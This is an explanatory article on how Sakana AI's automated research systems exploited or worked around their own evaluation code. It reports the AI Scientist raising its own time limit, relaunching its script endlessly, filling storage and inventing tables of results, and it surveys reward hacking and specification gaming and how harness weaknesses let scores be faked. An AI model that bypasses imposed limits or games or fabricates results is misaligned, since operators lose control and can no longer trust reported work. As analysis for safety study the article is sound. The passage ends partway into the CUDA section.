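# Automated research systems that exploited their own evaluation code: The AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer

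## How an automated research system runs and scores its own work

An automated research system is software that uses a large language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) to pick something to try, write the code for it, run the code and read the result. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced two such systems. The AI Scientist, announced in August 2024, ran machine-learning experiments and produced whole papers from them. It also edited its experiment code to lengthen a time limit. The AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, wrote programs for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) that Sakana presented as much faster than the standard ones, but some of the speedups came from a flaw in the test code.

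Some observers took these episodes as early evidence about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, while others saw ordinary bugs. Deciding between these readings requires some knowledge of how such a system runs and scores code, because different processes can produce the same odd result.

### The loop

Both systems are agents, meaning programs that repeatedly call a language model and carry out the actions it proposes. In each cycle, the model receives a task description and some existing code, and proposes a change. An ordinary program, the evaluation harness, then runs the changed code, checks the output and records a score such as the running time. The harness sends the model the score as text, or the error message if the code crashed, and the model tries again. The model's internal numbers were set during training and stay the same throughout,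 so only its input text changes between cycles.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly simple form of this loop. People supply a small working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. A coding assistant, Aider, plans a list of experiments and edits the program to carry them out. If a run fails or exceeds its time limit, Aider receives the error and can fix the code and try again up to four times. After a successful run, Aider reads the results, takes notes, revises its plan and edits the program again, for up to five rounds.

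The CUDA work adds competition between candidates. A CUDA kernel is a small program written in NVIDIA's CUDA language to run on its GPUs. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's revised paper on the subject, describes two stages. First, a model translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a kernel. The harness compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's to a precision of 0.00001, and after a failure the model gets a summary of the error and tries again. The second stage is an evolutionary search, which generates candidates in rounds and uses the best-scoring ones as examples for later rounds. In each round, the model proposes eight kernels, further model calls judge which look correct, and the harness tests and times the four rated highest on the GPU. For the next round,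 the model sees up to five kernels that passed, sorted from slowest to fastest, so that it can infer what makes a kernel fast.

The AI Scientist's experiments often aim to improve a number, such as a language model's prediction error, but the work can continue even if no result beats a score, as long as the code finishes without an error inside the time limit. Lu and colleagues still report that a few of its ideas amounted to cheating, because they leaked to the model some of the text it had yet to predict. In the CUDA search, by contrast, every kernel that passes the correctness test competes on speed, so a kernel can gain as much from a weakness in that test as from a real improvement, and possibly a good deal more.

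### The script and the harness

The agent is supposed to edit only the experiment script (experiment.py in The AI Scientist), while the harness starts that script, times it and reads the results. In practice, two common arrangements weaken this separation.

When the evaluation code is in the same directory as the agent's work, an agent that can write files can usually change the test and any stored answers. If a limit is set inside the script the agent edits, the agent can change that limit without touching any other file. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, give every agent a private copy of the project so that parallel agents don't overwrite each other's work, but each copy includes the evaluation code as well as the algorithm. They note that the risk of exploits becomes acute once agents can inspect and modify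 the evaluation code.

The other arrangement is a shared process. A process is a running program together with its memory. A harness often loads the candidate's code into its own process for convenience. Lange and colleagues load their kernels through PyTorch's own loading tools, which makes each kernel part of the program that called it. Code inside the process can, in principle, reach whatever the harness keeps there, such as the clock, the functions that do the checking and the memory that holds the correct answer, without altering any files. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, quotes a user who said that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." The scoring code presumably measured the length of a list, which the candidate's code now defined.

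The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach or use. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist had only minimal sandboxing and recommend strict sandboxing to anyone who runs it. However, a sandbox that holds the agent, the script and the harness together protects the rest of the computer but not the score.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

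*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead.

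Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the score used to train or select a system, and it includes tampering with the code that computes the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. It sorts cases by whether the score rewards the wrong thing or the environment allows a route nobody intended, but acknowledges that this distinction is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a narrower definition that is more useful for measurement, counting a gain on tests the agent can see as reward hacking when there is no gain on tests it cannot see.

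Suppose a harness scores sorting programs. It gives each program a list of 1,000 numbers, checks that 1,000 numbers come back, and records the speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the program's. The baseline takes 100 microseconds. In the first round, the model writes four programs.

| Candidate | What the code does | Numbers returned | Time (microseconds) | Recorded speedup |
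|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts correctly by a better method | 1,000 | 80 | 1.25x |
| B | Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | 994 | 70 | None: fails the test |
| C | Crashes | None | None | None: error message |
| D | Leaves out the sorting step and copies the input | 1,000 | 2 | 50x |

D wins by a wide margin even though it doesn't sort anything. The test checks only that the output has the right length, which is true of every correctly sorted list but also of many unsorted ones.

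A test that checks the order of the output instead can also be exploited. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used such a test to evaluate GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolutionary search, on a broken sorting program. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. Checking both length and order doesn't help much, because a program that returns 1,000 zeros passes. A sound test can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers of the input, or compare the output with a correct answer prepared beforehand. Sakana's CUDA harness does the latter, comparing each kernel's output with PyTorch's. But the correct answer must then be stored somewhere, and a program that can reach it can copy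 it faster than it can do the work.

### Selection without intent

Candidate D could easily be a mistake. The model wasn't trained on the score, and it may have dropped a line without noticing that the test was weak. The search keeps D anyway, because it selects only on score and D's is the highest. In the next round, the model's examples include D, marked as having passed and ranked as the fastest, and a reasonable imitation of D is another program that doesn't sort. Candidate A can no longer win, because a program that does sort would have to sort 1,000 numbers faster than D copies them.

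The more candidates a search tests, the more likely it is to find one that is faulty but passes the test. If a share *p* of all candidates are faulty in this way, and the candidates are independent, a search that tests *n* of them finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a model accidentally writes such a candidate once in a hundred tries, a rate most people would call reliable. A single round of eight candidates then includes at least one about 8 per cent of the time, and a search of three hundred does so about 95 per cent of the time.

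Ishibashi and colleagues saw the effect on a standard geometry problem, in which 26 circles must fit in a square of side 1 without overlapping and the goal is to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human solution scores 2.634. When the search ran with OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex and no check for exploits, the top recorded score exceeded ten billion. They warn that one such program can dominate the selection of parents, the programs from which the next candidates start, and so spread through the whole population. That is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. After they discarded every score above 3, the best remaining result from the unchecked runs was 2.63599, at least as good as the results from runs in which a second agent had screened out exploits. The exploits certainly ruined the ranking, but with only two runs per condition, it is less clear whether they also harmed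 the search.

Blind selection can even produce something that looks like deceit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test inputs never changed, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so the test could not measure how fast they were. When Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test. Selection had kept the variants that happened to stop at the right moment, and nothing in these programs could represent an examiner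 or a plan to fool one.

Unlike other sources of variation, a language model can read the test, comment on its weakness and write code that bypasses it. But the loop can produce a false score without any of this, and the score looks the same either way. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from the particular run, such as the model's logged reasoning or its intermediate edits.

Selecting agents by score does not always make them cheat more on other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote an agent and kept versions by their numerical grade, a process one would expect to favour score inflation. The researchers then measured reward hacking on part of KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark that tests AI-written kernels for correctness and speed on 250 neural-network operations. KernelBench was not used in the selection. The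 rate of reward hacking fell across successive agents, but the researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the fall.

### Predictions before 2024

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), before Sakana published. They gave the example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the code that computes its reward. For the agent, "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works". They also pointed out that any reward, however abstract, must be computed somewhere, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that computation. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and perhaps more severe as agents acted over longer periods. They conceded that the simple systems of 2016 might not show the problem at all, or that designers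 could correct it without much harm.

They also argued that the cases share general causes that make good objectives hard to write, in anticipation of the objection that each case shows only one designer's incompetence and the remedy is a better objective next time. The sorting test partly supports both views. A beginner could write a fix for every loophole in it, but each of the first two fixes left another loophole.

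Many actual cases had also been recorded. Lehman and colleagues collected 90 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, creatures and robots in software, and published 32 of them, first as a preprint in 2018 and then formally in 2020. Two more of the GenProg stories resemble what happened at Sakana. In one experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the target output, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Researchers had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth, because they saw the bugs as obstacles, fixed them and moved on. A collection of the best stories can't establish how often these things happen, but it does show that specialists knew about them. Jeff Clune, one of the collection's lead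 authors, is also an author of *The AI Scientist*.

A "warning sign" here means an observed behaviour that someone predicted in advance as an early form of a more dangerous one. Given this history, programs that exploit their scoring code were clearly predicted. Researchers have also described the dangerous later form. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a very advanced system that hijacks its own computer to set its reward to a high value, and Amodei and colleagues worried about agents with an incentive to coerce or harm a person whose judgement supplies the reward. It is less clear whether the small behaviour is an early form of the large one or merely resembles it. Candidate D needs only a slip and a weak test, whereas an agent that coerces its evaluator has to understand where its reward comes from and plan around the people who control it. An exploit that came from blind selection is therefore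 much weaker evidence of that danger than one in which the model recognized the limit and set out to get past it.

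## August 2024: what The AI Scientist changed in its experiment code

Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, and announced it in a blog post. *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from the US information-standards body NISO, dates the post to 13 August 2024. The system's odd edits came from individual runs, in which a language model read the result of its last attempt and changed the code, whereas the CUDA search bred competing programs. The blog post and the paper published with it describe the edits in noticeably different words.

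### From template to paper

Every run starts from a template that people write. It contains the experiment script, which trains a small baseline model, along with a plotting script and an empty conference paper. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates, covering small language models, diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step) and "grokking", where a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples.

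The model first generates ideas from a prompt that describes it as "an ambitious AI PhD student" and includes the experiment script and its previous ideas. For each new idea, it writes a title, a plan for changing the code, and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and decides whether the idea is new.

Next, the coding assistant Aider receives the idea, the baseline results and an instruction to plan at most five runs. The prompt gives the exact command that starts experiment.py, introduced by the words "After you complete each change, we will run the command", and requires in capitals that the proposed change use this command format. Aider edits the script and the harness runs it, with a timeout of 7,200 seconds (two hours) per experiment.

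After the runs finish, Aider edits the plotting script, writes notes on each figure and fills in the paper section by section. It is told to use only real results and citations. It gets up to 20 rounds to search for references and up to five to fix the document if it fails to compile.

Finally, an automated reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the text of the paper and scores it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 submissions to another conference, ICLR 2022. With the acceptance threshold set at a score of 6, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 0.65, against 0.66 for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 31 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers.

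In the full design, these reviews can inform the next round of ideas, but Lu and colleagues skipped that step in their experiments so that they could run many ideas in parallel. In those runs, at least, a good review couldn't have encouraged any of the edits described below. The pressure to change the code came from the need to finish the experiments, because an idea whose experiments kept failing never became a paper.

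### Models, costs and weaknesses

Lu and colleagues ran the system with four language models, each of which worked through 154 ideas across the three templates. The totals below add up their results for each template.

| Model | Finished papers | Mean review score, lowest to highest template | Approximate total cost | Cost per finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 3.44 to 4.05 | $750 | $9 |
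| GPT-4o | 45 | 2.92 to 3.70 | $900 | $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 90 | 3.13 to 3.32 | $30 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 2.00 to 2.31 | $360 | $5 |

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper, which fits the first two models taken together. The scores are low compared with the average of about 6 for an accepted NeurIPS paper. The system's own reviewer assigned them, and only Sonnet produced a paper that reached 6.

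The researchers also examined one of Sonnet's better papers. It named the wrong graphics processor, since the agent had no way of knowing which one was used. It reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure. One layer in its new network was supposed to enlarge the input, but the code used only two of the layer's four outputs, so nothing was enlarged. The researchers compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works, and advised readers not to take its papers at face value. A successor, *The AI Scientist-v2*, no longer needs a human-written template.

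### The script that relaunched itself

In one run, The AI Scientist added a system call that made the experiment script start itself again. Dharna and colleagues, two of whom helped create the system, identify the call as os.system, a Python function that runs a command as if someone had typed it into a terminal. Each new copy contained the same line and started another copy, without end. Because os.system normally waits for its command to finish, each copy would have waited for the next, and none could have exited.

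In their 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues describe "an uncontrolled increase in Python processes" that eventually forced someone to intervene by hand. Dharna and colleagues later wrote that the script called itself endlessly and crashed. Both accounts could describe the same ending, but the 2024 paper was written closer to the event and is more specific.

Sakana published a screenshot of the edit, and a reader transcribed the model's explanation in the comments on the blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*: "This will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes". The harness was going to start the next experiment anyway. The explanation is generated text, so it can't prove why the model made the edit, but it matches what the code did. It is about getting through a list of experiments and doesn't mention making copies for any other purpose.

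### A terabyte of checkpoints and some unfamiliar libraries

In another run, The AI Scientist edited the code to save a checkpoint at every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters that researchers keep so they can resume or inspect the run later. An update step is one small adjustment of those parameters, and even a short training run takes thousands of them.

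Lu and colleagues give no reason for the edit and don't mention any storage limit that it bypassed. Some experiments, such as a study of how a network changes during grokking, would justify frequent checkpoints, but hardly at every step. The most likely explanation is that the agent made a wasteful choice when nobody had given it a reason to save disk space. Of the four incidents, this one is the weakest evidence of anything beyond careless programming.

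The system also "occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries", which Lu and colleagues say made their safety concerns worse. A library is a package of code that other people have written, and importing it runs some of that code with the same permissions as the script. A malicious or faulty library can therefore do whatever the script can, which may be a great deal on a machine with little sandboxing. Lu and colleagues don't name the libraries or report that any caused harm. Programmers import unfamiliar libraries all the time, so the danger here came mainly from running the code without anyone reviewing it first.

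### From two hours to four

The best-known edit changed the time limit. According to the same transcription, the model's text began with "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds" and then proposed changes to experiment.py, the first of which was to "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". Dharna and colleagues say the resulting edit raised the limit from two hours to four.

Sakana's blog post describes a single case of this, while Lu and colleagues write in the paper that it happened "in some cases", when experiments exceeded the time limits, and that the system tried to extend the limit "instead of trying to shorten the runtime". Both accounts describe attempts, and neither reports an experiment that then ran for four hours.

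The model's text mentions the limit, so the model had clearly represented it. The edit therefore differs from the blind selection of a faulty sorting program, which doesn't require anything to represent the test. Whether the model had any indication that it shouldn't change the limit depends on where the limit was in the code.

There was also a reasonable case for a longer time limit. An agent can make an experiment faster by writing more efficient code, but it can also do so by running less of the experiment. The language-model template trains on a Shakespeare dataset three times, with a different random starting point each time, so that one lucky run isn't mistaken for a real effect. Dropping two of those runs would save time but weaken the evidence. A human researcher whose experiment needed four hours might well ask a supervisor for that time. The AI Scientist's loop had no step at which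 the agent could ask, and any change it proposed to the limit went straight into the code.

### A limit, not a score

A longer timeout lets an experiment run longer without changing how the code measures the result. If a language model trains for four hours, its measured prediction error is still accurate for a model trained that long. By contrast, the sorting program that copies its input has a recorded speedup for work it never did. The timeout edit was aimed at a condition for finishing, whereas reward hacking, as defined earlier, is aimed at the score.

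If a new method trains for four hours and its baseline trains for less, the new method may look better only because it had more time. Its reported result would be accurate, but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong. A careful reader could catch this by checking the training times, if the generated paper reported them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggled to run fair comparisons that control for runtime.

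The same system did sometimes invent a whole table of results. An early version of the writing prompt told it always to include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes, but it had not always run them. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. They list the invented tables among the system's common failure modes and the timeout edit under the heading of safety, although an invented table, whatever produced it, is much closer to scientific fraud than a longer timeout is. One reason may be that the invented table broke a norm of science, while the timeout edit looked like resistance to control.

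### "Safe code execution" and "bloopers"

The paper describes all four incidents in one paragraph, headed "Safe Code Execution", in a section on limitations and ethics. Lu and colleagues blame the "minimal direct sandboxing" of their implementation. They call the timeout edit creative but add that "the act of bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints has potential implications for AI safety", citing the collection of digital-evolution anecdotes that Jeff Clune co-wrote.

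The AI Scientist paper names three measures for stricter sandboxing. The first is containerization, which means running the code in a sealed-off environment with its own files and, if the operator sets them, its own limits on memory and processes. Those limits would keep a runaway script from overwhelming the rest of the machine. The second is a cap on storage, which would have stopped the checkpoints well short of a terabyte. The third is blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, to keep the system from downloading unapproved libraries. None of the three deals directly with the timeout unless the operator also moves the time limit from the script to the container's settings.

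The paper then describes "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and every run that produced a finished paper had noticed the error and fixed it. This was the same behaviour as with the timeouts, but here it was useful. When a run failed, Aider read the error message and changed the script until the message went away. The missing folder was a mistake and the time limit was deliberate, but the loop returned both to Aider as failures to fix. It would be hard to train or prompt an agent to stop changing time limits without also discouraging useful fixes, unless it also learns which obstacles are deliberate.

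Sakana's blog post had a lighter tone. Under the title "The AI Scientist Bloopers", it mentioned only the relaunch and the timeout, and showed the two code edits as screenshots. It also attributed a purpose to the system, writing that it "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success". The post said that sandboxing can mitigate these issues and promised an in-depth discussion in the paper, but that discussion amounts to the two paragraphs above.

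The paper and the blog post differ most importantly in how they describe the file that the system changed. Lu and colleagues write that the relaunching code went into "the experiment file", which The AI Scientist was supposed to edit. The blog post describes the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script", which sounds like a program rewriting the code that runs it. Press coverage used the stronger version, as in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, which quotes an Ars Technica report. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues described the episode under the heading "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" and quoted the system's creators as saying that it ran in "a controlled sandbox". That seems to conflict with the original paper's description of "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 wording is better evidence of how the system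 was set up at the time.

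## Did The AI Scientist break a limit? The argument over the code

Whether the edits count as breaking out depends on whether a sandbox confined the program, which is uncertain. Readers were already arguing about how to describe the edits in August 2024, soon after Sakana's announcement. The argument was largely about which file held the two-hour limit and what the prompt included about it.

### More compute, more storage, more copies

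The blogger under whose post a reader transcribed the model's explanations found the incidents alarming. He grouped them by what the system had gained, which was more computing time from the longer timeout, more storage from the checkpoints, and more copies of itself from the relaunching script, all to write a science paper. He presented this as instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both help it achieve them.

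He wrote half in jest and agreed that this was a harmless toy example. He thought harmless examples were the best kind, because they foreshadow a real problem before it can hurt anyone. He also thought it reckless to let a model write and run code without a sandbox. Nobody really disagreed with him on that, and Lu and colleagues recommend sandboxing in their paper.

Some press coverage went further than he did. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the model "rebooted systems" and that experts found the behaviour of the "rogue AI" chilling. Sakana had described a script that started more copies of itself, and none of its accounts mentions a reboot.

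Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent takes a resource because the resource helps it reach its goal. Saving checkpoints fits this badly, because it slows the training and fills the disk, which makes the experiment less likely to finish. One commenter said that edit had no bearing on the thesis. The relaunching script did not help the paper either. Of the three supposed gains, only the longer timeout would have helped the system finish its work, so the argument for instrumental convergence depends mostly on that edit.

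### Which file held the timeout

The same commenter went through the code Sakana had released and wrote the most detailed rebuttal. The timeout is in the harness, a separate file called perform_experiments.py. As the commenter understood the setup, the agent couldn't modify that file and perhaps couldn't even see it.

The changed lines in the screenshot, however, call time.time(), a Python function that returns the current time in seconds, and compare the result with a variable named og_t0. Nothing in the released harness looks like this, but the released versions of experiment.py use the same variable to measure how long training takes. The model's text also names experiment.py as the file to modify. The commenter inferred that an earlier version of the experiment script had contained its own timer, alongside the training code, and that the model had changed this timer. If so, Sakana was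 wrong to describe the system as modifying "its own execution script", because the agent had changed part of the experiment, as Sakana had asked it to do.

There is strong evidence that the edit was in experiment.py, but the evidence for how a timer got into that file is weaker, because none of the released templates contains one. The edit's effect would have depended on how the time limit was set up at the time.

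| Where the two-hour limit was | Effect of raising it to four hours in experiment.py |
|---|---|
| Only in the harness, as in the released code | None: the harness still stops the run after two hours |
| Only in experiment.py | The run can last up to four hours |
| In both files | The script no longer stops itself, but the harness still stops it after two hours |

The time limit may not have been only in the script. The model's text begins "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds", which reads like a message from a harness that has just stopped a run. A timer inside the script could have printed the same words. But if the harness sent them, the edit was probably futile, because the limit that stopped the run was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

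It is also possible that the agent wrote the timer itself. Aider edits the same script several times while working on one idea, and one option in the model's text was to "add a mechanism to handle timeouts". If an earlier edit added a two-hour check, the later one only revised the agent's own work.

The agent does not alter the harness in any of these cases, though it probably could have, at least indirectly. With so little sandboxing, the running script presumably had the same permissions as the program that started it, so it could have overwritten the harness file or shut the harness down. Either would have been much better evidence that the system was working against its operators than the actual edit, which changed a number in the file that was already open for editing.

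### What the prompt said about time

The commenter found nothing in the released prompts or code comments that told the model not to change the timeout, or that distinguished the experiment from the program running it. A published copy of the prompt in *perform_experiments.py* supports him, as it does not mention time at all. A model given this prompt would have encountered the two-hour limit only as an error, after a run exceeded it.

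He noted two gaps in his own argument. Aider adds its own text to the prompt, and he had not traced all of it. The earlier timer, which nobody outside the project has seen, might have included a comment warning against changes. Even then, he argued, the agent would have been changing its experiment, not the program that ran it.

That is a good answer to the claim that the system rewrote itself, but a weaker one to the complaint that it ignored a limit, since permission to edit a file doesn't cover every possible change to it. Lu and colleagues write of "our imposed time limits", so they plainly meant the limit to hold. Judging by the released prompt, they didn't tell the agent this, and the model did not infer it from the number alone.

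### "We will run the command"

The commenter had a simpler explanation for why the script relaunched itself: the model misread the prompt. In "we will run the command", "we" means the harness, which the model can't see. The prompt also demands, in capitals, that the change use the same command format. This was supposed to mean that the edited script must still work when the harness starts it with exactly that command, but it can also be read to mean that the change itself must run the command. A model that read it this way would add a line to experiment.py that launches experiment.py, which is what the screenshot shows.

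The model's misreading explains why it made a system call to this particular script and said the purpose was to start the next experiment. The alarmed interpretation doesn't explain this, because a general tendency to make copies could take many forms.

The prompt's ambiguity made the misreading possible but not likely, though. The prompt does say that "we" will run the command, and Lu and colleagues put several hundred ideas through the system but report only one run that relaunched itself. This assumes that the prompt was the same in that run.

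The relaunch did get past a limit stated in the prompt, the maximum number of runs for each idea, because the harness doesn't count the extra runs a script gets by restarting itself. The alarmed side could have argued more strongly from this limit than from the timeout, because the model had seen this one, assuming the prompt resembled the released one. But the case for deliberate evasion is weak, because the model's text doesn't mention running out of runs, and the run counter would have mattered only after several experiments.

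### A junior engineer's mistake

Before the code-level rebuttal appeared, another commenter had compared the system to a junior engineer. Asked to fix a failing test, an inexperienced programmer sometimes raises the timeout or changes what the test checks. The test is only one way to show that the code works, but the programmer treats passing it as the whole task. The commenter thought The AI Scientist had a similarly shallow grasp of its task and did the first thing that would clear the error, and saw no sign of deception or of an interest in resources for their own sake.

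*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a later independent test of the system, is consistent with this account. Aider started from a template of 255 lines, or 6,260 characters. Its first round of edits added 529 characters on average, and the next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21, so the script grew by about 13 per cent in total. Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't resolve, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings of a parameter, from 2 to 5, but the system left the parameter at 2 throughout. The paper concludes that the system cannot critically assess its own results.

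An agent like this is unlikely to have been following a plan to gather resources. However, the evaluators were judging research quality and do not report any edits to time limits. A system can be bad at research but quite reliable at removing whatever stops its code from running, because it gets much clearer feedback on the second task.

The commenter who proposed the junior engineer comparison also acknowledged its limits. He wrote that in a sense it doesn't matter whether a system fully understands the situation or just notices, correctly, that a constraint is keeping it from the checkmark. Either way, it has removed something that people put there on purpose, and he was willing to call that misaligned behaviour. He denied only that the episode conclusively demonstrated instrumental convergence.

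He is surely right that the cause makes no difference to the person cleaning up the machine, but it makes a large difference to what one should expect next. If the model misunderstood, a clearer prompt should mostly stop the behaviour, and more capable models should do it less. If the model would treat any limit as an obstacle, clear instructions won't help much, and more capable models will find better ways around it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by running the same tasks with one added sentence saying that the time limit is fixed and the agent must work within it. None of the accounts describes such a test. The closest evidence is the case of the invented tables of results, which the creators say one added instruction resolved. That mildly favours the misunderstanding explanation, although an instruction about writing a paper is quite different from one about a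 time limit.

A commenter who counted himself among the pessimists about AI agreed with the rebuttal, writing that he had begun drafting a similar correction and stopped when he saw that the main points were already there. The wording of the news coverage also shifted. Slashdot quoted an Ars Technica report that described the system as "modifying its own code". CIRICS's reprint on a Quebec university site, *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code to extend runtime*, describes it as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The words "attempting" and "experiment" make this version more accurate, but it also says the experiment file "controls how the system operates", which is true of the harness, not the experiment file.

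### "Sneaky ways" and a "controlled sandbox"

The creators' statement in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues moves back towards the alarmed reading. They recall letting the system run code "within a controlled sandbox", with a two-hour budget, and say that it "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". Much of the rest repeats Sakana AI's 2024 blog post almost word for word, including the sentence about extending the timeout instead of making the code faster. The statement is therefore closer to an expanded version of the original account than to an independent one, and the references to a sandbox and to "sneaky" behaviour are among the additions.

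There is no sign of the concealment that "sneaky" suggests. The model wrote that the run had timed out and that the script needed a longer limit. The creators add that such attempts are easy to spot, and they save "Machiavellian" for agents that might come later. Elsewhere in the collection, Dharna and colleagues nevertheless cite the timeout edit as an example of how a model can "explicitly lie or cheat to achieve its goals". They put it beside a model that told a human worker it was blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. That model, which by their account had extensive human guidance, made a false statement that the worker acted on. The timeout edit wasn't a lie, because nobody received a false statement about it, though one could call it cheating if the model knew the rule.

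The two descriptions of the sandbox might both be true in a narrow sense. The 2024 phrase "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" leaves open some protection outside the code, such as a machine used for nothing else. Lu and colleagues did run most of their experiments on a single server with eight GPUs. But the incidents show that the environment's controls were limited, since no storage cap stopped the checkpoints early and no process limit stopped the relaunching script before a person did.

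Outsiders who ran the released code also had to arrange their own protection. Sakana AI's setup steps have the user start experiment.py directly from the command line. A Japanese walkthrough of the released code warns that the AI keeps installing new libraries during experiments and recommends running everything inside a container. These sources don't establish what protections the researchers had on their own server, but they make it unlikely that a strict sandbox was a standard part of the project.

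The commenter who read the code said there was no sandbox, which is a little stronger than the paper's wording. The disagreement matters less for the timeout than it first appears, because an edit to a script inside a sandbox would have stayed inside it, and without a sandbox the system had nothing to escape from. Dharna and colleagues also write that the system sometimes "targeted the *evaluation sandbox* itself", but neither of the edits they reproduce does that. One changes a time check and the other adds a command, both in the experiment script. Their caption for the second edit places it "within the experiment script", directly below a general caption about the system's "own execution scripts".

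### Records that would settle it

Nobody disputes that the model made both edits or that its job was to edit experiment.py. The released prompt contains no rule about time. It is unclear whether the original prompt or timer contained such a rule, whether the edit had any effect, and which of the four language models wrote it. Sakana does not name the model in any of its accounts, although the four differed greatly in ability.

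The commenter noted, as a caveat to his whole reconstruction, that the screenshots match nothing in the experiment logs Sakana AI released, even though the company had announced that it was releasing its "full experimental results" with the code. The most likely explanation is that the edits came from development runs before the final ones. The paper mentions an early version of at least one prompt, so the system was changing while the researchers worked on it. The commenter opened a GitHub issue to ask about the mismatch. If Sakana replied there, the 2026 collection doesn't include the answer. It reproduces the screenshots from the old blog post without giving a log, date or code version.

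The records may well exist. Lu and colleagues say the system stored copies of all files when it executed them, so that others could reproduce the results. If it already did so in the development runs, the copy of experiment.py from just before the edit would show whether it had a timer and whether a comment protected the timer. Comparing that copy with the original template would show who wrote the timer. Aider's chat history would contain the complete prompt and the error message. The harness code from the same day and the duration of the next run would together show whether the longer limit had any effect.

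The alarmed interpretation of this one edit would be largely right if the files showed that a researcher had written the timer and marked it as not to be changed, and that the next run lasted more than two hours. The model would then have read a rule and successfully overridden it. If the timer had no such mark, the mistake was as much the researchers' as the model's. If the harness still stopped the next run at two hours, the edit changed a number that had no effect on the run.

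## February 2025: how the AI CUDA Engineer wrote and scored GPU programs

Sakana's second system scored programs by their running time, whereas the disputed timeout in The AI Scientist affected only whether an experiment finished. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a report dated 20 February 2025, describes a process that starts from ordinary PyTorch code and searches for the fastest kernel that does the same calculation. Sakana revised the report without changing its date after an outsider found a flaw in the test code, and some of its figures are lower than the ones Sakana first advertised.

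### Why a custom kernel can beat PyTorch

PyTorch is a general-purpose library of ready-made kernels. When a network adds two arrays and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, PyTorch normally launches one kernel to read both arrays from the GPU's main memory and write back the sums. A second kernel then reads the sums and writes the final result. Each launch takes time, and with operations this simple the GPU spends much of its time moving data. A custom kernel can do both steps in a single pass, a technique called fusion. When the AI CUDA Engineer fused these steps in ResNet18, a well-known image-recognition network, the speedup over PyTorch reached 1.32x.

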